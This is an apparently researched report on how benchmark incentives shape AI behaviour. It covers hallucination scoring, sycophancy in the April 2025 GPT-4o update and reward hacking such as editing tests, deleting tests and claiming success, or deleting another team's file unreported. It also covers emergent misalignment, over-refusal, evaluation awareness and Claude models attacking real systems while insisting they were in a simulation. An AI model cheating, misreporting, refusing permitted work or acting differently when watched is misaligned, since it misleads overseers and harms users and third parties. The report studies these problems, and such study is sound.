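In November 2025 Artificial Analysis began testing models with a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the benchmark, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models are told to answer only if they are confident. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and a partly right answer or no answer earns 0. The overall score ranges from −100 to 100.

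Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth with a score of zero. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but answered about 49% of the questions incorrectly. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of just 4.8. It answered 36% of the questions correctly and about 31% incorrectly.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the share of a model's failures in which it gave a wrong answer rather than a partial answer or no answer. Google's models have changed the most on this measure. Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*. The next version's rate was 38 points lower, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. By late 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was down to 4% in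 Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

The last figure comes from a revised test, which dropped questions that had become too easy. The revision probably explains little of the fall, because the rate covers only questions that models failed, and they rarely failed the easy ones. Google had clearly changed how its models behave when they don't know something.

It is harder to say whether AA-Omniscience caused this change. The timing fits, and the benchmark had drawn attention to Gemini 3 Pro's high hallucination rate. But customers also dislike false answers, and OpenAI had made its small GPT-5 model far more cautious than o4-mini before the benchmark existed. OpenAI accepted a slightly lower accuracy score in doing so, which also shows that accuracy leaderboards do not force developers to encourage guessing.

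Anthropic has adopted the same kind of scoring. As Kalai and colleagues note, its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a document about the model's abilities and risks, uses a "net score" that gives 1 point for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. Anthropic's later model Claude Fable 5.2 leads AA-Omniscience v1.1 with 67 points, but mostly because it knows a lot. It gets 79% of the questions right, so its score implies that it gets about 12% wrong. On the questions it doesn't get right, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time.

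A penalty influences developers only if it affects the rankings they care about. Artificial Analysis included AA-Omniscience in its main Intelligence Index, where accuracy and the hallucination rate at first counted for 6.25% each. In version 5.0, accuracy counts for 10% and avoiding hallucinations for 5%, according to Raschka in *AA Intelligence Index*. The new weights make guessing more attractive. If a model answers half of the questions correctly and declines the rest, one more guess raises its expected score when its confidence is above one-half, whereas the old weights required confidence above two-thirds.

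The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on what the model is for. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), which tests products that answer questions from a collection of documents, deducts 4 points for an error, so answering raises a product's expected score only when its confidence is above 80%. The test doesn't disclose the penalty to the products, because it is meant to measure how they behave for ordinary customers.

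Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the penalty for wrong answers in each question, as in a human exam. They argue that no single confidence threshold suits every use, and that a good model should guess when asked to and decline to answer when errors would have serious consequences. They concede that unstated penalties are more realistic in one way, since users rarely say how confident they want a model to be.

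A model can be too cautious. On KGHaluBench, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions, which the benchmark's paper warns can severely limit a model's usefulness. A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on AA-Omniscience v1.1.

### What voters reward

Many requests, such as those for advice or a wedding speech, have no correct answer to check against. Developers often measure the quality of responses to them by what people prefer, using votes on sites like Arena or ratings from their own users.

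In August 2024 Arena's operators measured how much style affects these votes. They added four differences between the competing answers to the calculation that turns votes into ratings: length, and the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. A length advantage of one standard deviation raised an evenly matched model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in headings, lists or bold text raised it to less than 51%.

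A model with a 56% chance of beating another leads it by about 43 points on Arena's scale, which can be a difference of several places in the ranking. When the operators removed the estimated effect of style, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena later made the style-adjusted ranking its default.

The correction may go too far, because an answer can be longer for a good reason, such as including a step the other one left out. The votes alone don't show whether extra length is padding or useful detail, so the 56% is not a pure measure of bias.

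In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to label about 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

These studies show what voters favour, and there is also some evidence of what happens when developers train on such preferences. Prasann Singhal and colleagues found in 2023 that rewarding a model for length alone reproduced most of the improvement from training on human preferences, although a model judged the final comparison. Sharma and colleagues followed Anthropic's Claude 2 through reinforcement learning and saw some kinds of sycophancy increase. The model was already sycophantic before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed. Meta's special Arena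 version of Llama 4 shows that developers sometimes deliberately cater to voters' tastes.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy came from user ratings in ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

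OpenAI trains such updates by reinforcement learning with several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. This update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

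In OpenAI's usual tests before release, the update generally scored well on automatic tests of abilities and behaviour. In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare their reactions with everyone else's, users seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who chat with each model, said it "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and style.

OpenAI's published rules for its models discouraged sycophancy, and its staff had discussed the risk, but none of the tests that decided a release measured it. OpenAI acted on the favourable numbers despite the testers' unease.

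By Sunday 27 April the model's misbehaviour was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

Approval scores influenced both the training of this model and the decision to release it, but the evidence for their effect on the release is much better. OpenAI says directly that it released the update because of positive signals from users. Its claim that thumbs-up ratings in training made the model sycophantic is only an early assessment. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI did not publish a comparison with a version trained without the thumbs-up reward.

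OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with honesty, reliability or personality as reasons to stop a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

In the sycophancy test in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published that August, GPT-5's main model scored 0.052 and a recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, so a better result on a similar test is unsurprising. Early measurements from real conversations are more informative, and OpenAI reported that sycophantic answers there became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones.

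## Why do models cheat on tests, and does cheating spread to other behaviour?

Thumbs-up ratings can reward a model for pleasing people without helping them. Automatic checks have a similar weakness, because a model that passes without doing the task still gets full marks. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating, although "cheating" here doesn't imply that the model means to deceive anyone.

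Suppose a model has to write a function that counts the vowels in a word, and it can see the three tests: "banana" should give 3, "sky" 0 and "queue" 4. An honest solution checks each letter. A cheating solution returns the expected numbers for those three words but doesn't work for any others. Both pass all three tests, so they get the same score.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model is trained to repeat attempts that pass an automatic check, a successful cheat makes further cheating more likely. Suppose GRPO compares eight attempts, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Seven are honest but wrong, and one cheats and passes. The average reward is 0.125. The cheating attempt scores 0.875 above the average, so training strongly encourages it and discourages the honest ones. If the honest attempts had also passed, all eight rewards would have been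 equal and training would have changed nothing. Models therefore learn to cheat mostly from tasks they can't yet solve honestly.

Faulty tasks are especially risky because some are impossible to solve honestly. Some SWE-bench Verified problems, for instance, test for functions the description doesn't mention. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that training on such problems would teach a model to work out what the grader checks for instead of following the prompt, and the habit might carry over to other tasks.

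There is some evidence that reinforcement learning increases cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models multi-step tasks in which they could take shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, took shortcuts 13.9% of the time, much more often than DeepSeek-V3, which was built from the same pretrained model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never took one, although Anthropic also uses reinforcement learning, which suggests that a developer can use the method without producing a model that cheats often.

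### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

When a model passes an ordinary test, it is often hard to tell whether it cheated. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) solved this problem by making the tasks impossible. It took programming tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter problems, and changed the tests to contradict the task descriptions.

The "one-off" version changed a single expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. The "conflicting" version kept the original test and added a copy with a different answer, so a normal program could never pass both. The models could read and edit the tests, but were instructed to leave them alone, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the description. Any pass meant a model had broken these instructions.

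GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. The 54% is better evidence of cheating, because a model could mistake one altered test for a clarification of a vague description, but it can't satisfy two contradictory tests without cheating. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, which were simpler and which the models worked on without tools.

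Small changes to the conditions had large effects on the conflicting tasks:

| Change | Source of the tasks | GPT-5's cheating rate | o3's cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter instructions | LiveCodeBench | 92% → 1% | over 85% → 33% |
| An option to stop and ask for human help | SWE-bench | 54% → 9% | 49% → 12% |

Both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions asked them only to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so a demand to pass every test doesn't explain the high rates in the first row. Giving models the option to stop reduced cheating much more in OpenAI's models than in Claude Opus 4.1. Without that option, a model had to keep submitting answers to a task it couldn't do. Scoring rules that give no credit for "I don't know" similarly push models to answer when they don't know the answer.

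Other changes involved a trade-off. Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating almost to zero, but the models did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Letting the models resubmit after a failure raised their average pass rate on the solvable SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%, but it also raised cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.

### Cheating on ordinary benchmarks

Impossible tasks show how readily a model cheats, but measuring how much cheating adds to its score on a normal benchmark requires examining what the model did in each run. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, first looked for suspiciously high scores from o3 and found cheating in three groups of tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). It then read every run in those groups and found many more cases. An audit that looks only at the most successful runs can therefore miss most of the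 cheating.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a much larger audit by the security company Dreadnode. Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark in which a model must break into a practice system and find a hidden string called a flag. Each model attempted every task under three sets of instructions, for 1,518 runs in total. A language model and a program checked every run for cheating, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

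With neutral instructions, the average pass rate was 41.5%. Models cheated in 37.1% of those passes, and counting those as failures lowers the rate to 26.1%. All but one of the models cheated, mostly by looking up published solutions or searching the test's own files for the flag. The most affected model's pass rate was about five times what it was with cheated passes excluded.

An earlier audit of Cybench by NIST, the US standards agency, found only four cases in which a model solved a task by finding the answer online. Three involved GPT-5 and one involved o3. Kouremetis tested newer models and gave all of them web-search tools, and either difference could explain part of the gap.

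The neutral instructions did not forbid looking up solutions, so many of these models hadn't broken a rule. Their scores were still misleading as a measure of hacking skill, because a model can copy a published solution without being able to solve the task itself. But some models that looked up an answer might have solved the task without it, so 26.1% probably understates what they could do.

Cheating under stricter instructions is better evidence of disobedience. When Dreadnode banned these shortcuts and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the share of runs in which a model tried to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed at least one task by cheating. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each had only 23 tasks, so one extra case would raise a model's rate by more than 4 percentage points.

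The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. All five tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 did so 14.1% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models didn't admit to cheating when asked.

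Better test design could prevent some of this. NIST notes that agents that can run code or use the internet have many more ways to get around a test than models that only answer questions. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, by Wang, Li and colleagues at UC Berkeley (2026), reviews past incidents and identifies eight recurring flaws in benchmarks for agents. It turns these into a checklist for designers and introduces BenchJack, a system for auditing benchmarks. The paper argues that designers should treat security as a basic requirement, because leading models cheat even without being trained too narrowly on a particular test.

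Fixing the flaws would make scores more accurate, but a model might still cheat wherever a check is weak. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) therefore deliberately adds shortcuts to a benchmark of command-line tasks. The designer knows exactly what each shortcut looks like, so a program can count how often models use it without relying on a human reader or another model.

### Programs that work only on the test

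A search for high scores can also produce solutions that exploit a test, even if no one asks for them. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, had Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 speed up kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. In each round, a model rewrote a kernel, and the harness measured its speed and checked its results on a few known configurations, such as particular data sizes. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. After the search, the harness tested the winning kernel on a configuration that the search had not used.

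The searches produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster on the known configurations, but 16 did not keep this gain on the new one. In nine of the 16, the model had tuned the kernel specifically for the tested configurations, although its instructions required a general solution. Three used strategies that suited only the tested sizes or data, and two gave wrong results outside the test. Gallego judged the remaining two harmless, because a real improvement could not have shown up on the new configuration.

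Claude Opus 4.7 made one kernel 8.14 times as fast on the tested configurations but 10% slower than the original on the new configuration. Its explanation called the case it had sped up "the benchmark case". One of Gemini's kernels was 36.5 times as fast in the test but gave wrong results on the new configuration.

Twelve of the 16 failures were less dramatic. These kernels ran at 88% to 102% of their original speed on the new configuration, so a user would have lost the promised improvement but little else. The other four became much slower or gave wrong results.

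The count of 16 also leaves out some kernels tuned to the test. Three task descriptions mistakenly revealed the configuration that Gallego had meant to keep secret, and four kernels that passed the final check contained special code for it. When Gallego repeated the searches without that information, the special code disappeared in all four cases. About the same share of kernels passed the final check overall, but one of GPT-5.5's kernels fell from 2.31 times the original speed on the secret configuration to 0.68 times.

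Gallego also proves how quickly such a search can inflate a score. If each round reveals only whether the new version beat the old one, then after *k* rounds on *N* test cases, the largest possible inflation grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{N}}$$

The possible inflation doubles with four times as many rounds and halves with four times as many test cases. A program can reach the limit only if it recognises individual test cases and performs differently on them, much as the kernels did. The search can produce such a program without any intention to cheat, because it keeps whatever scores best.

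### From cheating to other misbehaviour

A model that has learned to exploit weak checks may have picked up only a few tricks, or it may have become less trustworthy in general. In 2024, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks with increasingly serious opportunities to cheat. In the early tasks, it could earn more reward by echoing a user's political views. Later, it could alter a checklist to make unfinished work look complete. Finally, it could edit a copy of its own code to increase its reward. Training on each stage made the model more likely to cheat in later stages it hadn't yet trained on.

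That experiment used artificial tasks, so Anthropic later tried something closer to its real training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, its researchers gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew could be cheated on, and the model learned to cheat.

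The model also began to misbehave in other ways that nobody had trained it to. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious characters in test scenarios, and sometimes tried to sabotage code for AI safety research. Ordinary safety training based on chat conversations made the model behave well in similar conversations, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent.

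The researchers prevented most of this wider misbehaviour by saying in the training instructions that exploiting the check was acceptable, a method they call "inoculation prompting". They think a model learns from its training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding forbidden cheating also strengthens those other traits. If the model has permission, exploiting the check no longer counts as bad behaviour. Even with this method, the model still learned to exploit the check, so its benchmark scores would still be inflated.

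This is good evidence that cheating can cause wider problems, but it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary training. The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and supplied information about how to exploit them. A developer that fixes its tasks or filters out successful cheating attempts would give a model much less practice at cheating.

Other experiments support the general finding. *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of gaming harmless tasks, such as writing poems, became more likely to misbehave elsewhere. According to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Anthropic published research in August 2026 in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

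*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common ways of removing this wider misbehaviour can instead hide it, so that it appears only when something in the context triggers it. A developer that tests the model only in ordinary contexts could then wrongly conclude that the misbehaviour was gone.

Models in everyday use also sometimes exaggerate their success. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real programming sessions and found severe cases in about 2% of them. In one, an agent asked to update a set of tests deleted a test it couldn't convert, then said it had converted the tests. This looks like behaviour that a weak check would reward, but the sessions don't show whether training on such checks caused it. Models that cheat more on agent tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions. This may reflect a common habit, but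 a developer's priorities could also explain both.

Cheating can also do harm outside a test without changing a model's wider behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into outside systems in connection with a cybersecurity benchmark. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra has since called for minimum standards, enforced equally for everyone, to remove the incentive for models to cheat on tests.

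### Do newer models cheat less?

In December 2026, news outlets reported that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models cheat far less than their rivals, as in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). The figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests from the AI security company Gray Swan. The company tested 20 models on 25 scenarios and measured the share of runs in which each model cheated.

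| Model | Runs with cheating, average of 25 scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The scenarios covered more than cheating on benchmarks. Faisal explains that Gray Swan counted three kinds of behaviour: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and doing something off limits. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting this.

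The scenarios took place in 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times, so the results are imprecise. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the other 24. The order of the leading models is uncertain, but a gap as large as the one between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Neon is unlikely to be due to chance. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

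Some of the improvement could still come from cheating that is harder to see. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 11 November 2026) reports a small experiment in an environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when a line was added saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

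The findings are very tentative, according to the post, and come from a single environment, but they suggest that Fable 5.2 may cheat less when it recognises a test. If so, tests would underestimate how much it cheats at work. In peralice's wider benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, whereas Gray Swan's figure was 4.1% for both models. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of scenarios.

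Fable 5.2's descriptions of its work also made cheating harder to spot. At first, peralice thought the automatic graders were wrong to flag some runs, because the model's descriptions of its solutions sounded honest. The code showed that the graders were right. Fable had used different numbers from the ones it described, and the differences changed what the solution did.

How well models detect cheating depends on the task. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found that a language model was very good at recognising clear cases of cheating on programming problems, and that hidden tests improved detection only slightly. In the experiments by Zhong and colleagues, however, models monitoring other models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks.

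OpenAI's own results have a similar limitation. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But Transformer, a publication about AI, notes that OpenAI considers Astra much harder to monitor than earlier models. Flags could therefore have dropped partly because the monitor missed more misbehaviour.

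Missed cases probably can't explain all the progress in Gray Swan's results. A deleted file can be detected whatever a model writes about it, and the gaps between some older and newer models are very large. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will make developers compete on safety as well as ability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). If they do, the cheating rate will become a target too. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, but developers can still train their models on similar ones.

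## What happens when safety is judged by test scores?

Gray Swan's tracker is one of many benchmarks that measure how safely a model behaves rather than how much it can do. Most are simpler than Gray Swan's scenarios. They send the model harmful requests, and a grader counts how often it refuses or rates how harmful its answers are. Developers publish the results and use them when deciding whether to release a model, so these scores can shape models just as accuracy scores do.

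*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) uses a typical design. Its 300 requests cover ten topics, such as weapons, fraud and self-harm, at five levels from clearly safe to clearly harmful. Researchers class each answer as a full refusal, a partial refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, then usually merge these into "refused" and "complied".

When a grader rates how harmful a model's answers are, a model can score well because it is too weak to write anything dangerous. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about US crimes, checked whether this explained the good score of Gemma-2B, a very small model. Gemma refused 62.9% to 92.4% of the time, depending on how testers tried to get round its safeguards. When they succeeded, it could write answers about as specific as those of larger models, so its good score came mainly from refusals.

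### Refusing harmless requests

If a test contains only harmful requests, a program that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A developer who trains a model to do well on such a test may end up with one that won't explain how to "kill" a Python process, which just means stopping a running program. Researchers call this over-refusal.

XSTest, released in 2023, was the first benchmark dedicated to models' refusal of harmless requests, according to *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026). It used 250 safe prompts that resembled dangerous ones. OR-Bench later expanded the idea to 80,000 prompts. Among the 32 models it tested, those with stronger safety training tended to refuse more harmless requests.

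Developers now often report both unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones, as Anthropic's system cards do. Weidener and colleagues note that developers openly compete to refuse fewer harmless requests, but that there was no shared test of these claims for scientific work.

RefusalBench uses 141 questions about protein design in 47 groups of three. Each group sets the same task for an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous microbe, and a protein that is either a toxin or from a tightly controlled organism. In May 2026 the researchers ran every question five times on 19 models. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

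A high refusal rate does not show that a model refuses the right requests. The researchers therefore used Youden's *J*, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups:

$$J=P(\text{refuses}\mid\text{dangerous})-P(\text{refuses}\mid\text{harmless})$$

A model's *J* score is the share of dangerous requests it refuses minus the share of harmless ones it refuses, so a model that refuses everything scores 0, as does one that refuses nothing. A model that refuses 90% of dangerous requests and 60% of harmless ones scores 0.3, while one that refuses 70% of dangerous requests and 5% of harmless ones scores 0.65. Grok 4.20 had the highest *J* in RefusalBench, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7's *J* was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and it was no better at refusing the riskiest requests.

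*J* has limits too. Scientists have legitimate reasons to study toxins, so a refusal is not always the right response. A simple count of refusals also misses the hedged, partial help that nine of 18 frontier models tended to give with the riskiest prompts.

The score may not measure the model itself. Almost all of Anthropic's refusals had the same recorded reason, which suggested to the researchers that they came from Anthropic's service around the model rather than from the model's judgement of each case.

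### Safety scores that rise with ability

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general ability. They gave many models an ability score each, using the single factor that best explained the differences between the models' results on ordinary tests. They then checked how closely the results on each safety benchmark correlated with those scores.

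Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks were strongly correlated with models' general capability. These included TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report a higher "safety" score and claim progress without doing any specific safety work, a practice they called "safetywashing". On some other benchmarks, more capable models scored worse. They did worse on a test of dangerous knowledge, for instance, because they had more of it.

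A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A model that gives fewer false medical answers because it knows more medicine is safer to ask. But the improvement would probably have happened without the developer's safety methods, so it is weak evidence that they work. The study covered models from 2024 and earlier, and the correlations may differ for current ones.

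### Can models tell when they are being tested?

A more capable model may also score higher because it is better at recognising a safety test. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues became the first to systematically measure how well AI models can tell when they are being tested, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). They showed nine leading models records of 1,000 conversations and tasks from 61 sources, and asked whether each came from a test. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent tasks.

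Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 records. They asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world, and chose the questions that worked best for each model. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

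Models' apparent ability to spot tests may partly be recognition of writing style. In one experiment, every model judged real conversations written by Claude more realistic than those written by GPT or Gemini models, and the choice of conversations could change the ranking. Models might also lie when asked whether they are being tested. If they don't, direct questions probably give an upper limit on how often they spot tests unprompted, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked.

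To find out what models notice unprompted, researchers look for remarks such as "this appears to be a test" in a model's written reasoning. These remarks vary a lot with the model and the test:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from making them in 20% of cases to 80% over the course of its training, according to Li and colleagues.
- GPT-5.6 Sol made them in 16% of Apollo Research's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5, as Forkast reports.
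- Eleven of the 15 models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) stayed below 5% in every condition, though that study was not a safety test.

A model that remarks less often on being tested doesn't necessarily recognise fewer tests. Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer such remarks than its predecessor, but according to its system card, quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, it can often distinguish tests from real use without saying so.

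Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined whether six open-weight models internally distinguish evaluation from real use. They compared the models' internal activity on prompts that began "You are talking to a real user" with their activity on prompts that mentioned an AI evaluator. The difference in activity helped to separate benchmark questions from real conversations in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7 at the best point in each. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. The signal could also partly reflect style, since benchmark questions look different from casual chat.

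A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested can affect ordinary benchmarks too. According to the OECD's record of the incident (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was being tested and identified the test as BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Anthropic also corrected the model's scores for answers reached in unintended ways, which lowered its best score with several agents only from 86.81% to 86.57%. The case is important mainly because the model named the particular benchmark.

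### Does awareness change behaviour?

In *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?*, Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues (2025) gave the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B the same tasks in two forms, one worded like an exam and the other like a request at work. The exam wording made the model's reasoning longer, often by hundreds of characters, and made it less likely to give only the answer. Accuracy improved little or inconsistently. On code-repair tasks, the exam wording improved the layout of the answer but not the repair.

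The exam version also asked the model to "show your work", while the other version asked for just the answer. The model may therefore have written longer responses because it was following instructions, not because it recognised a test. The result is still a useful warning about benchmarks that give credit for presentation.

Awareness of being tested has had larger effects in safety tests. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, reported in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased its covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more likely to misbehave in some tests when Anthropic suppressed signs of this awareness. In a small experiment by peralice, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated much less when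 told that the task was part of a benchmark.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found a smaller effect. When they added or removed remarks about testing in the reasoning of open-weight models, the models' answers changed little or not at all. The results need not conflict, since recognising a test and acting on that knowledge can be separate abilities. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which the two varied independently.

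Test results can be hard to interpret when evaluators don't know whether a model behaves differently because it recognises the test, even if nobody has shown that it does. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

### Does training cause it?

OpenAI found in March 2026, in work with Apollo Research, that a model can learn to recognise safety tests without being trained on them, though such training might also teach it to. The researchers examined part of o3's reinforcement learning that came before any safety training and was meant only to improve the model's abilities. During that stage, the share of alignment tests in which o3 remarked on being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

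The model also reasoned more about how tasks were graded or monitored, which the researchers call "metagaming". It searched its surroundings for supposed graders. Metagaming may have increased because thinking about the grader helps a model earn rewards on many kinds of task. This explanation is likelier than longer reasoning alone, because metagaming also increased in one test where the length of the reasoning hardly changed.

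Later safety training had mixed effects. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. On a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about the test.

Pretraining probably contributes as well. The developers of Olmo 3 publish versions of the models from several stages of training, so Heidari and colleagues could compare them. The internal distinction between tests and real use already existed after pretraining. It became clearer when the models learned from example answers, and changed little after that.

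Neither study shows how much test-like training tasks contribute, because the models also changed in other ways. A better experiment would train two copies of a model to the same level of ability, one on tasks that look like benchmarks and the other on tasks that look like real work. If the first copy were better at spotting unfamiliar tests, and behaved differently when it spotted them, the style of the training tasks would be the likely cause.

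### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

A model may also behave *worse* because it thinks it is in a test. During cybersecurity tests, four Claude models gained access to real outside systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic reported three of the incidents in July 2026 and the fourth in September.

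At first, Anthropic thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed those targets were simulated. In September, after a fuller investigation, it concluded that some of the models had been too ready to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library while repeatedly writing that it was in a simulation. When separate copies of the model were shown individual pieces of the same evidence without the earlier conversation, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

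The researchers also re-ran the model from points in the incident with clearer evidence that the systems were real. It wrote more often that it might do harm, but it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. This suggests that its claim to be in a simulation was at least partly an excuse to finish the task. Another model had correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

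Anthropic suggests that training may make models too quick to assume that a task is simulated, because many training tasks are. It found no single cause of this biased reasoning, and the milder forms did not become more common over training.

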